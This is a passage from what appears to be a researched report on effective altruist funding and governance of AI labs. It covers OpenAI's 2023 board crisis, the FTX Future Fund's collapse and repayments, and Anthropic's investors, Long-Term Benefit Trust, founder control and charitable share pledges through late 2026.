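On Saturday, or possibly Sunday, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered both Amodeis being on a call, and thought Toner was the most supportive director. He was "very unhappy about it". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

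Meanwhile, Altman was trying to return. When he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she answered, "Sam this is very bad." McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned. Over 750 people signed it, nearly the whole company, including Sutskever. He later said he had feared that OpenAI would not survive, and called his switching sides "a Hail Mary".

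The directors gave in on Tuesday night, and Altman was back by Wednesday. Toner and McCauley resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. In return, Altman accepted an outside investigation and stayed off the board until the investigation ended.

### Altman's side and the lawyers' review

Altman told the jury in 2026 that his removal was an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so", and he admitted that he had not always told the truth. He mostly responded to specific accusations by asking to see the testimony or saying he was unaware of them. Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman had been forthright with him.

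OpenAI's lawyers attacked the process more than the facts. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked Murati's stories with the other people in them, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It said the board had fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to reply. A harsher verdict on Altman would have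 been awkward for the board that commissioned the review, which had already taken him back.

### Belief or broken trust

Many people assumed at the time that effective altruists had removed Altman because he was building AI too fast. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer brought up that Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, that Karnofsky had led it, and that Karnofsky was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. When executives warned after the dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner told them that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

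This evidence looks weaker beside OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI had already said in its 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a dangerous race. A director did not need to be an effective altruist to take that seriously. By Sutskever's account, the merger talks also came after the dismissal, so they may have been a search for a new leader.

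A bigger problem for this theory is that Toner and McCauley cast only two of the four votes. The other two came from Sutskever, who started the process and opposed the merger, and D'Angelo, who is not known as an effective altruist.

The directors' complaints were mostly about honesty. Toner cited Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight. McCauley also cited lying, repeated crises and complaints from senior staff. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman apparently kept the board uninformed about the release of ChatGPT, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Her testimony supports Sutskever's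 memo but is hardly independent of it, because she was his source.

Loss of trust is the better explanation for the removal, but beliefs about AI probably affected how much dishonesty the directors would tolerate. McCauley said they were losing confidence in their ability to oversee the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. A director who thinks a product might kill everyone has more reason to object when its maker misleads her about a safety check. Those beliefs may also explain why Toner would accept the company's collapse, which an ordinary corporate director would have seen as the worst possible result.

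### Why legal control was not enough

The board's right to dismiss Altman was never seriously in doubt, but the company's value lay in its staff, and they could leave. Musk had made this point in the 2017 negotiations, when he told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to walk out. They replied that once OpenAI was on course for AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual, but in 2023 Musk's view proved more accurate.

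Employees had financial reasons to want Altman back. Many owned equity, and investors were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, the sale would have been lost. But according to courtroom coverage on the website SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

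Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and had agreed to invest $10 billion that year. Its offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees meant that those threatening to resign could do so within days. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept full control of an almost empty company, while its former employees built the same systems at Microsoft, which had no duty to humanity in its charter.

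The directors made things worse by explaining so little. They gave staff only a phrase about candour, while Altman, a popular chief executive, was phoning employees himself. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. If the board had prepared a public case, found a successor and spoken to Microsoft first, it might have held out longer, though each step would have made Altman more likely to learn of the plan.

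### What the grant bought

Open Philanthropy had planned in 2017 to judge the partnership by whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks, and whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

It was right about the first. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Agreement seems to have lasted less well, since many of the people closest to Karnofsky left OpenAI for Anthropic.

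Concrete effects of the grant and board seat are hard to find. The EA Forum commenter wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that influence on a board is hard to prove. OpenAI did become less open, as Open Philanthropy had hoped, but Sutskever had written a year before the grant that it should. It employed safety researchers, but Amodei and Christiano were there before Karnofsky. His reported objection to a for-profit company may have helped delay one, though Musk's quarrel with the other founders is enough to explain the delay. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years but does not seem to have published one.

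The board seat may have had its largest effect after Karnofsky gave it up. If Toner joined because of the connection Karnofsky had established, the grant helped supply one of the four votes against Altman, who would have stayed if only three directors had voted against him. Open Philanthropy cannot have planned this, and the result was the opposite of what it wanted. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had broken up both teams working on long-term safety.

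### The board and foundation since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* values that stake at roughly $130 billion. At the $852 billion valuation, it would be worth about $220 billion.

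The foundation also kept formal control. Under the 2025 terms, it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves. Of the four directors who voted against Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board when the new structure took effect.

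Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up a great deal in its dealings with investors without properly working out what it was getting in return. Microsoft's lawyer asked him which part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford with a stake worth $200 billion. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more. Musk had asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman, but the jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

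Most of the foundation's wealth is in shares, and its early grants were small compared with that wealth. In one round, it gave nonprofits working on civic engagement and job training $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the $130 billion. Don Howard, who runs a Californian foundation for low-income workers, called it "an embarrassingly small amount". The round was still larger than the $30 million Open Philanthropy had paid for its partnership with OpenAI.

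## The FTX Future Fund and the collapse of a major donor

For about nine months in 2022, AI safety groups could seek very large grants from the new Future Fund as well as from Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the fund. FTX went bankrupt that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. The fund closed, and some of its grantees had to return the money.

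### Earning to give

"Earning to give" means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. If a graduate turns down a job at a charity, someone else will probably do it almost as well. If she becomes a trader instead and gives away $200,000 a year, she can pay for several workers the charity could not otherwise have hired. The argument assumes her trading does little harm.

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that William MacAskill put this case to Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to a profile that readers quoted under MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX*, Bankman-Fried replied, "Yep. That makes sense." Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm. MacAskill clearly influenced what he meant to do with his money, but Bankman-Fried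 was mathematically gifted and might well have gone into finance anyway.

In autumn 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research. They planned to donate half its profits, and almost all the early staff were effective altruists. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million. Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million, far more than his recorded gifts to MIRI. TIME's sources said that without such donors Alameda would have needed months to raise close to that much, and on worse terms. Donors to effective altruism therefore helped to build the fortune that later funded it. Bankman-Fried started FTX in spring 2019.

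### The fund and its regrantors

In February 2022 the Future Fund (2022) announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could distribute up to $1 billion. Its focus areas included AI, pandemics, better institutions and effective altruism itself. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, was chief executive, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The money came mainly from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund received about 1,700 applications in its first round.

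The fund also tried "regranting". It invited 21 people to spend its money as part-time grantmakers for about six months, with budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars each (Future Fund, 2022). Each regrantor found projects and recommended grants, and the fund's staff checked mainly for conflicts of interest, legal problems and possible harm. The fund paid regrantors according to the number and quality of their grants. It was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruists already supported, because it wanted to find new ones.

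Like Tallinn's S-process, regranting let one enthusiast fund a project that others might have rejected. But the Future Fund did not publish the regrantors' names, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a regrantor had funded a friend.

TIME reports that the fund granted more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, while EA Forum's *Future Fund* says about $100 million. The lower figure may come from an earlier count or leave out money that was only promised. AI's share is also uncertain. In September 2022 the fund's staff said they had spent "tens of millions of dollars" on the area. If all of that, at least $20 million, came from the fund, AI received at least an eighth of the $160 million.

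About a fifth of the total, $33 million, went to organisations connected to MacAskill. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which he co-founded, got $13.9 million. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker he advised, got $17.9 million, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where he chaired the advisory board, got $1.2 million.

### A prize for changing the funder's mind

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published argument moved its opinion about AI far enough, and up to $1.5 million for larger changes. AGI here meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The starting probabilities were Beckstead's own:

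| Claim | Fund's probability | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) pointed out that the fund's prize was much larger than those philosophers usually compete for, and that entrants won by changing the judges' beliefs. The smallest of these awards was more than three times the average research grant from Musk's 2015 gift. To guard against its own bias, the fund arranged for a panel of forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions to look for entries it had wrongly passed over.

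A funder that pays people to prove it wrong deserves admiration, but the prize also shows how a donor can decide which questions researchers work on. A reader of the announcement noted that an argument about how hard the problem is to solve could matter as much as one about the size of the risk. Suppose the risk is 15% and $1 billion would remove a tenth of it, or 1.5 percentage points. That benefit would fall to 0.15 points if the risk were really 1.5%, or if the money removed only a hundredth of a 15% risk. Only a finding about the size of the risk could win one of these prizes. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly.

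The questions outlived the fund. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a replacement contest on two of the same three, with $225,000 for six winners.

### The collapse and the repayments

Alameda had been using FTX customers' deposits. Prosecutors said that from 2019 Bankman-Fried spent billions of dollars of this money on trading, political donations, charity and investments, including a stake in Anthropic. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

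The fund's five staff and advisers, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned together. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably break many of its promises. Beckstead later said the AI prizes were very unlikely to be paid and advised entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest.

Recipients also had to worry about money they had already spent. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some of the payments the company made while insolvent. Gifts are especially vulnerable because the company got nothing of equal value in return.

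The largest group of recipients belonged to Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that provided a legal home for about a dozen projects. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Longview and two AI groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that the charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.2 million of this and the American one $22.5 million. The total is less than the $31.8 million that TIME counts for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview alone, perhaps because some of their grants never arrived.

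Some projects had already spent money FTX's foundation had only promised. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, calls this "embarrassing" in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Because the projects shared a legal home, a claim over one project's grant threatened all of them. Such a claim could have harmed BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety, even though BlueDot never received the money.

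Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had accepted a Future Fund grant even though one of its decision-makers thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest. In a comment on the resignation statement, this person explained that taking his money left more of other donors' money for everyone else, and that Lightcone expected the grant to give it more independence. But it borrowed from a different funder to buy a property, partly because it wanted to avoid a long entanglement with FTX. The FTX estate also made a claim on the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

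### Whether the ideas encouraged the fraud

Effective altruism had grown steadily until 2022, and FTX's collapse damaged it badly, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Critics charged that the movement's reasoning had encouraged the fraud and, separately, that its leaders had failed to check a donor.

The first charge starts from the worry that people who judge actions only by their results will lie or steal if they think it will do enough good. A more specific version concerns risk. Most people would not bet everything they own at slightly favourable odds, because losing it all would hurt them more than doubling it would help. Someone who plans to give the money away has less reason to refuse, since a second billion dollars might save nearly as many lives as the first.

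Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling a fortune and a 49% chance of wiping it out. Each bet raises the expected fortune by 2%, so a donor who cares only about the expected total should keep betting. After ten bets the expected fortune is 22% larger, but the chance that any money is left is about one in 840.

There is some evidence that Bankman-Fried thought this way. A former Alameda employee recalled him saying publicly that the firm had bet everything on FTX while giving it less than a 20% chance of success. But another commenter on the resignation statement pointed out a flaw in applying this reasoning to what he did. A gambler can lose no more than his fortune, but he can also do net harm by ruining customers and disgracing the causes he supports. An effective altruist who did the calculation properly would have to count that harm.

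The New Republic argued in 2026 that effective altruism gives rich people moral permission to pursue wealth. It cited an exchange after the collapse in which Bankman-Fried admitted as much to a journalist. If his altruism was only a disguise, though, it can't have been his motive for fraud. It would explain why people trusted him, which is a problem for the second charge. A former colleague guessed that he had always been more interested in power than in doing good, but asked readers to give this guess very little weight.

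The people who first tried to remove Sam Bankman-Fried were also effective altruists. They had heard the same arguments about expected value and still objected to his bookkeeping and his lies. The movement's ideas probably help explain why he wanted so much money, and perhaps why he took such large risks with it. The evidence that these ideas led him to deceive his customers is much weaker.

### Who received the warnings

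Better evidence supports the charge of poor checking. In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried with written accusations of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out. He refused, and they resigned along with about half of the 30 staff.

TIME reported, based on documents and interviews with mostly anonymous sources, that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried's honesty before and after this confrontation. At least three people spoke to MacAskill. In an email that TIME saw, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the centre did not answer TIME's questions about why.

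By 2022 Beckstead was running Bankman-Fried's fund. That year MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

None of the people who gave these warnings said they had reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud of this size. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by another employee who left in 2018, disputes parts of the story. TIME quotes someone who said Bankman-Fried threatened to destroy critics, but this employee had openly told job applicants not to join, and Bankman-Fried had not minded. The firm even paid the employee for a share of the company that the two had discussed but the employee had never signed for. But the employee considered Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive and agreed that Alameda's poor accounting was a sign of what might follow.

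MacAskill has said he had no idea about the fraud. According to Podcasts Distilled's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*, a summary of one of his interviews, he explained that once Bankman-Fried's companies thrived and attracted venture capital, many people, including some former staff, decided that they had misjudged him or that he had matured. People with more access to FTX's business have also faced claims. Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026) reports that the law firm agreed to pay $54 million to people who lost money, and an accounting firm almost $11.8 million.

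This is a good answer to the accusation that the movement's leaders should have discovered the fraud, but it does not adequately explain why they promoted a man whose former colleagues called him a liar. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, a New Yorker article, similarly argues that the leaders could not have known that FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore the warnings.

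### The inquiries and the reforms

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former prosecutor who led the investigation, added that witnesses at the trial had named only four people who knew: Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang and Singh. The Future Fund had named the same four people as its donors when it launched.

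Whether leaders knew about a crime is a much narrower question than whether they had heard that someone was dishonest. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's questions in 2023 because the investigation was still going on. When it ended, Effective Ventures published the main finding but no details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. MacAskill discussed FTX on podcasts and collected further comments in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). No published inquiry has established what each leader heard in 2018 and 2019 and what they did about it.

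Robinson does not plan another investigation. He argues that the people who know the most have legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet and would probably demand anonymity, so readers could not judge the findings. The Mintz investigation and related legal work had already cost over $750,000. These objections are reasonable, but Robinson runs one of the organisations that an inquiry would examine.

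The Charity Commission, Britain's regulator, concluded in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the trustees of Effective Ventures' UK charity had acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed. It was more critical of how the charity had handled conflicts of interest before then. Beckstead and MacAskill were trustees while also working with FTX's foundation and the Future Fund, so it was sometimes unclear for whom they were acting. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. The commission found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests. Both resigned during the inquiry.

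Every board member of the two Effective Ventures charities left, for various reasons. The charities appointed chief executives, hired more lawyers and finance staff, and began choosing trustees more for operational experience than for a background in philosophy. They also decided to close and to turn their projects into separate organisations, so that one bad donor could not endanger all of them.

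The charities now check anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Their main tool searches for legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Robinson doubts that the new checks would have uncovered FTX's fraud. But he says Effective Ventures now also gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had offered the movement's leaders such judgements of him in 2018.

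## Anthropic, from effective altruist investors to a source of donations

Effective altruists and people close to them supplied much of Anthropic's early money, and FTX's bankruptcy estate inherited about 8% of the company. By late 2026, money was due to flow back from Anthropic. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have set aside or promised shares worth more than $200 billion for charity and other public purposes.

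### The investors of 2021 and 2022

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. Bankman-Fried's companies FTX and Alameda Research also invested early, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Most accounts date their investment to the second round, in 2022, but *Anthropic's S-1*, a post by Augment on an investment blog, dates it to 2021.

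Vox reported in July 2023 that Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion in total. Its third round had brought in $450 million, and Google had invested some $400 million. The first two rounds therefore raised between $600 million and $1 billion, depending on how much of Google's money was part of the third. By June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so the first two rounds supplied less than 1% of the total.

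Shareholders from Anthropic's first funding round could also elect a director, and in 2023 theirs was Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder. Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, had earlier helped govern OpenAI. There seems to be no public record of Muehlhauser changing a decision.

In 2024 the FTX estate sold Anthropic shares to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million. Augment treats this as the price of the estate's whole stake, but the sale may have covered only part of it. The estate had customers to repay and could not easily wait years to see how Anthropic did. If it had kept the shares, and new share issues had diluted its stake from 8% to 2%, that stake would have been worth $30 billion at the listing, several times the $8 billion of customers' money that was missing in 2022.

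*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Tallinn among the early investors who stood to gain from a listing. As with DeepMind, he invested in a company whose work worried him. He also funds groups that want to halt such work, so his profits from Anthropic could help pay for their campaigns. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to address their own conflict of interest.

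### The founders and effective altruism

When Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Dario Amodei were both doctoral students, they spent a car ride discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good, Kaplan recalls in an Associated Press report published by KSL. The conversation probably took place before effective altruism had a name, so they may have come to the idea independently of the movement.

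Later ties are easier to document. The founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. So have more than 60 current and former employees, according to a Financial Times count cited by Dagens PS. Ben Mann published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer describes him as a co-founder, though he is not among the seven founders listed in Anthropic's prospectus. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined.

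Dario Amodei nevertheless says he is not part of the movement, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, has also distanced herself from it. Their denials are compatible with these ties, since people can give to effective charities without accepting the movement's other views or wanting its name. After FTX collapsed, the founders also had a commercial reason to avoid the label. The evidence shows that effective altruism was common among the people who built Anthropic, but not that the movement directed them.

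### The trust and its trustees

In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic has argued that these powers push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But if shareholders chose all the directors, they could still replace any director who gave that purpose more weight than they wanted.

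In 2023 Anthropic gave part of this power to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It holds a special class of share, Class T, which pays no dividends and which it cannot sell. Under the original plan, the trust would gain the right to elect three of five directors in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money. Trustees receive modest pay and no Anthropic shares. Anthropic's board and some other people close to the company picked the first five, who would then choose their own successors without a veto from executives:

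- **Jason Matheny** led RAND, which Open Philanthropy had funded.
- **Neil "Buddy" Shah** led the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been managing director of GiveWell.
- **Kanika Bahl** led Evidence Action, a global development charity.
- **Zachary Robinson** was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures.
- **Paul Christiano** had founded the Alignment Research Center and had advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI.

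At least three of the five had therefore worked for or advised organisations central to effective altruism. Christiano later left for a post in the US government, and Shah now chairs the trust. More recent trustees have come from public life. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

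The directors it has chosen have even less connection to effective altruism. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Muehlhauser is no longer a director. Effective altruists have thus lost formal power at Anthropic while its staff's shares have made the movement much richer.

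The trust did not obtain a majority until 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan's appointment gave it four of the seven directors. The business ethicist Kingston answers "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects most of the board. One reason for doubt is that another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. This ended the trust's majority of sitting directors after less than seven weeks, leaving it with three of six. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, regained the deciding vote because he could usually break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), found that Kreps's seat was still vacant on 7 October.

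### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*) and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company to wait. If management refused, the directors they had elected could block the release or dismiss Dario Amodei, and the trustees could replace any of those directors who would not act. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

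The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters however many ordinary shares the company issues. They hold the share through a separate company, Founder LLC, and decide by majority how to vote it. The share lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

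Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which the company allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who pledges more therefore gets a larger say in any attempt to overrule the trust. Class E expires when Class F does. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

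Before the listing, investors appear to have had a different way to overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, partly because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust. loops could not find this rule in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the agreement governing the trust, which Anthropic had not published. Two weeks later, the company was courting investors for the listing, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

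OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they lost because staff threatened to leave. At Anthropic, staff who sided with the founders in a similar dispute could vote with them, which might prevent a walkout. It also makes the trust weakest in a disagreement with the founders about safety, when an outside check would be most useful. The founders' control protects the company from investors who want faster profits, but it leaves the public relying on the founders' judgement.

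### Karnofsky and the safety policy

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led development of the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company announced on 24 February 2026. The policy sets out how the company plans to manage the dangers of its models as they become more capable.

Semafor reported that the new version dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits Karnofsky's stated preference for safety measures that don't slow companies down. It is defensible, because a company that pauses while its rivals continue may achieve little. But the old promise mattered most when competitors were close, and the new version no longer requires a pause in that situation.

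Karnofsky led the work on this document, so he probably had more direct influence over it than over anything OpenAI did while he was a director. He also had a larger conflict of interest, because he is married to Daniela Amodei. Her stake was worth nearly $7 billion in February if it matched Forbes's estimate of the founders' average, and a pause could have greatly reduced its value. Nothing on record suggests that the money swayed him, and colleagues who weren't married to a founder also had shares to protect.

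### The fund, the staff gifts and the pledges

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and sold shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Three arrangements could turn shares into donations.

**The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund** received 5% of the company, or nearly 850 million shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which retells a TechCrunch report, says the fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The fund might also support charities or pay groups of people directly. It can advance Anthropic's mission in other ways too, so some of the money may not go to charity. Its stake may grow by two percentage points each time the company's value rises by more than 50% of what it was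 at the listing. The next threshold is $124.50 a share. If the fund then held 7%, its stake would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice its value at $83 a share.

**Anthropic matches staff gifts** of shares to charity. It adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each donated by newer employees. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, charity receives 4,000, worth $332,000 at the listing price. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion. With $80 billion for the fund, the total would be $156 billion at a share price of roughly $95.

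All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Dagens PS notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. TechCrunch's total does not appear to include this money.

In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Forbes estimated that each of its seven founders owned 1.8%, a stake worth $6.84 billion. Their pledges to donate 80% came to about $5.47 billion each, or about $38 billion in total.

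The prospectus allows a more exact calculation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's shares on 30 September, from 241 million for Daniela Amodei to 245 million for Dario. Together they had 1.70 billion shares, 80% of which is 1.36 billion. The figures include some stock options and, for Dario, shares he can vote but may not own, so the pledges could be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

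| | Price per share | Founders' 80% | Public Benefit Fund | Shares reserved for matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | company worth $380 billion | $38 billion | not yet announced | not known |
| Listing price | $83.00 | $113 billion | $71 billion | $46 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $152 billion | $95 billion | $61 billion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $112 billion | $70 billion | $45 billion |

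The last price comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Between the first trade and that close, four trading days later, the founders' pledges lost $40 billion in value. That loss exceeds what the pledges were worth in February and is about five times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. If the price fell to half its listing level, the pledges would be worth $56 billion. If three of the seven founders also didn't keep their pledges, about $32 billion would remain.

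Charities cannot spend most of this money yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They may also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors claim the tax benefit at once and choose recipients years later. The Amodeis each sold about 1.4% of their holdings, worth over $280 million, the day after trading began.

If the founders gave 1% of their pledged shares to AI safety each year, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year at the listing price, twice what its main philanthropic funders gave in 2025. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism. The Associated Press also mentions global health and animal welfare.

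Some donors changed their plans before any of the money arrived. In late 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, reasoned that if charities were about to receive a great deal of money, a dollar would do more good now than later. He thought he would probably give sooner as a result. This applies the argument from neglectedness to the timing of donations. Relying on future donations is risky, however, and in 2022 some of the Future Fund's grantees had spent money they expected but never received. Kaufman points out that, unlike with FTX, nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares if the company later failed. But a charity that hires staff because it expects gifts can still run out of money if the share price falls before the gifts are made.

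### Gifts to the company's reviewers

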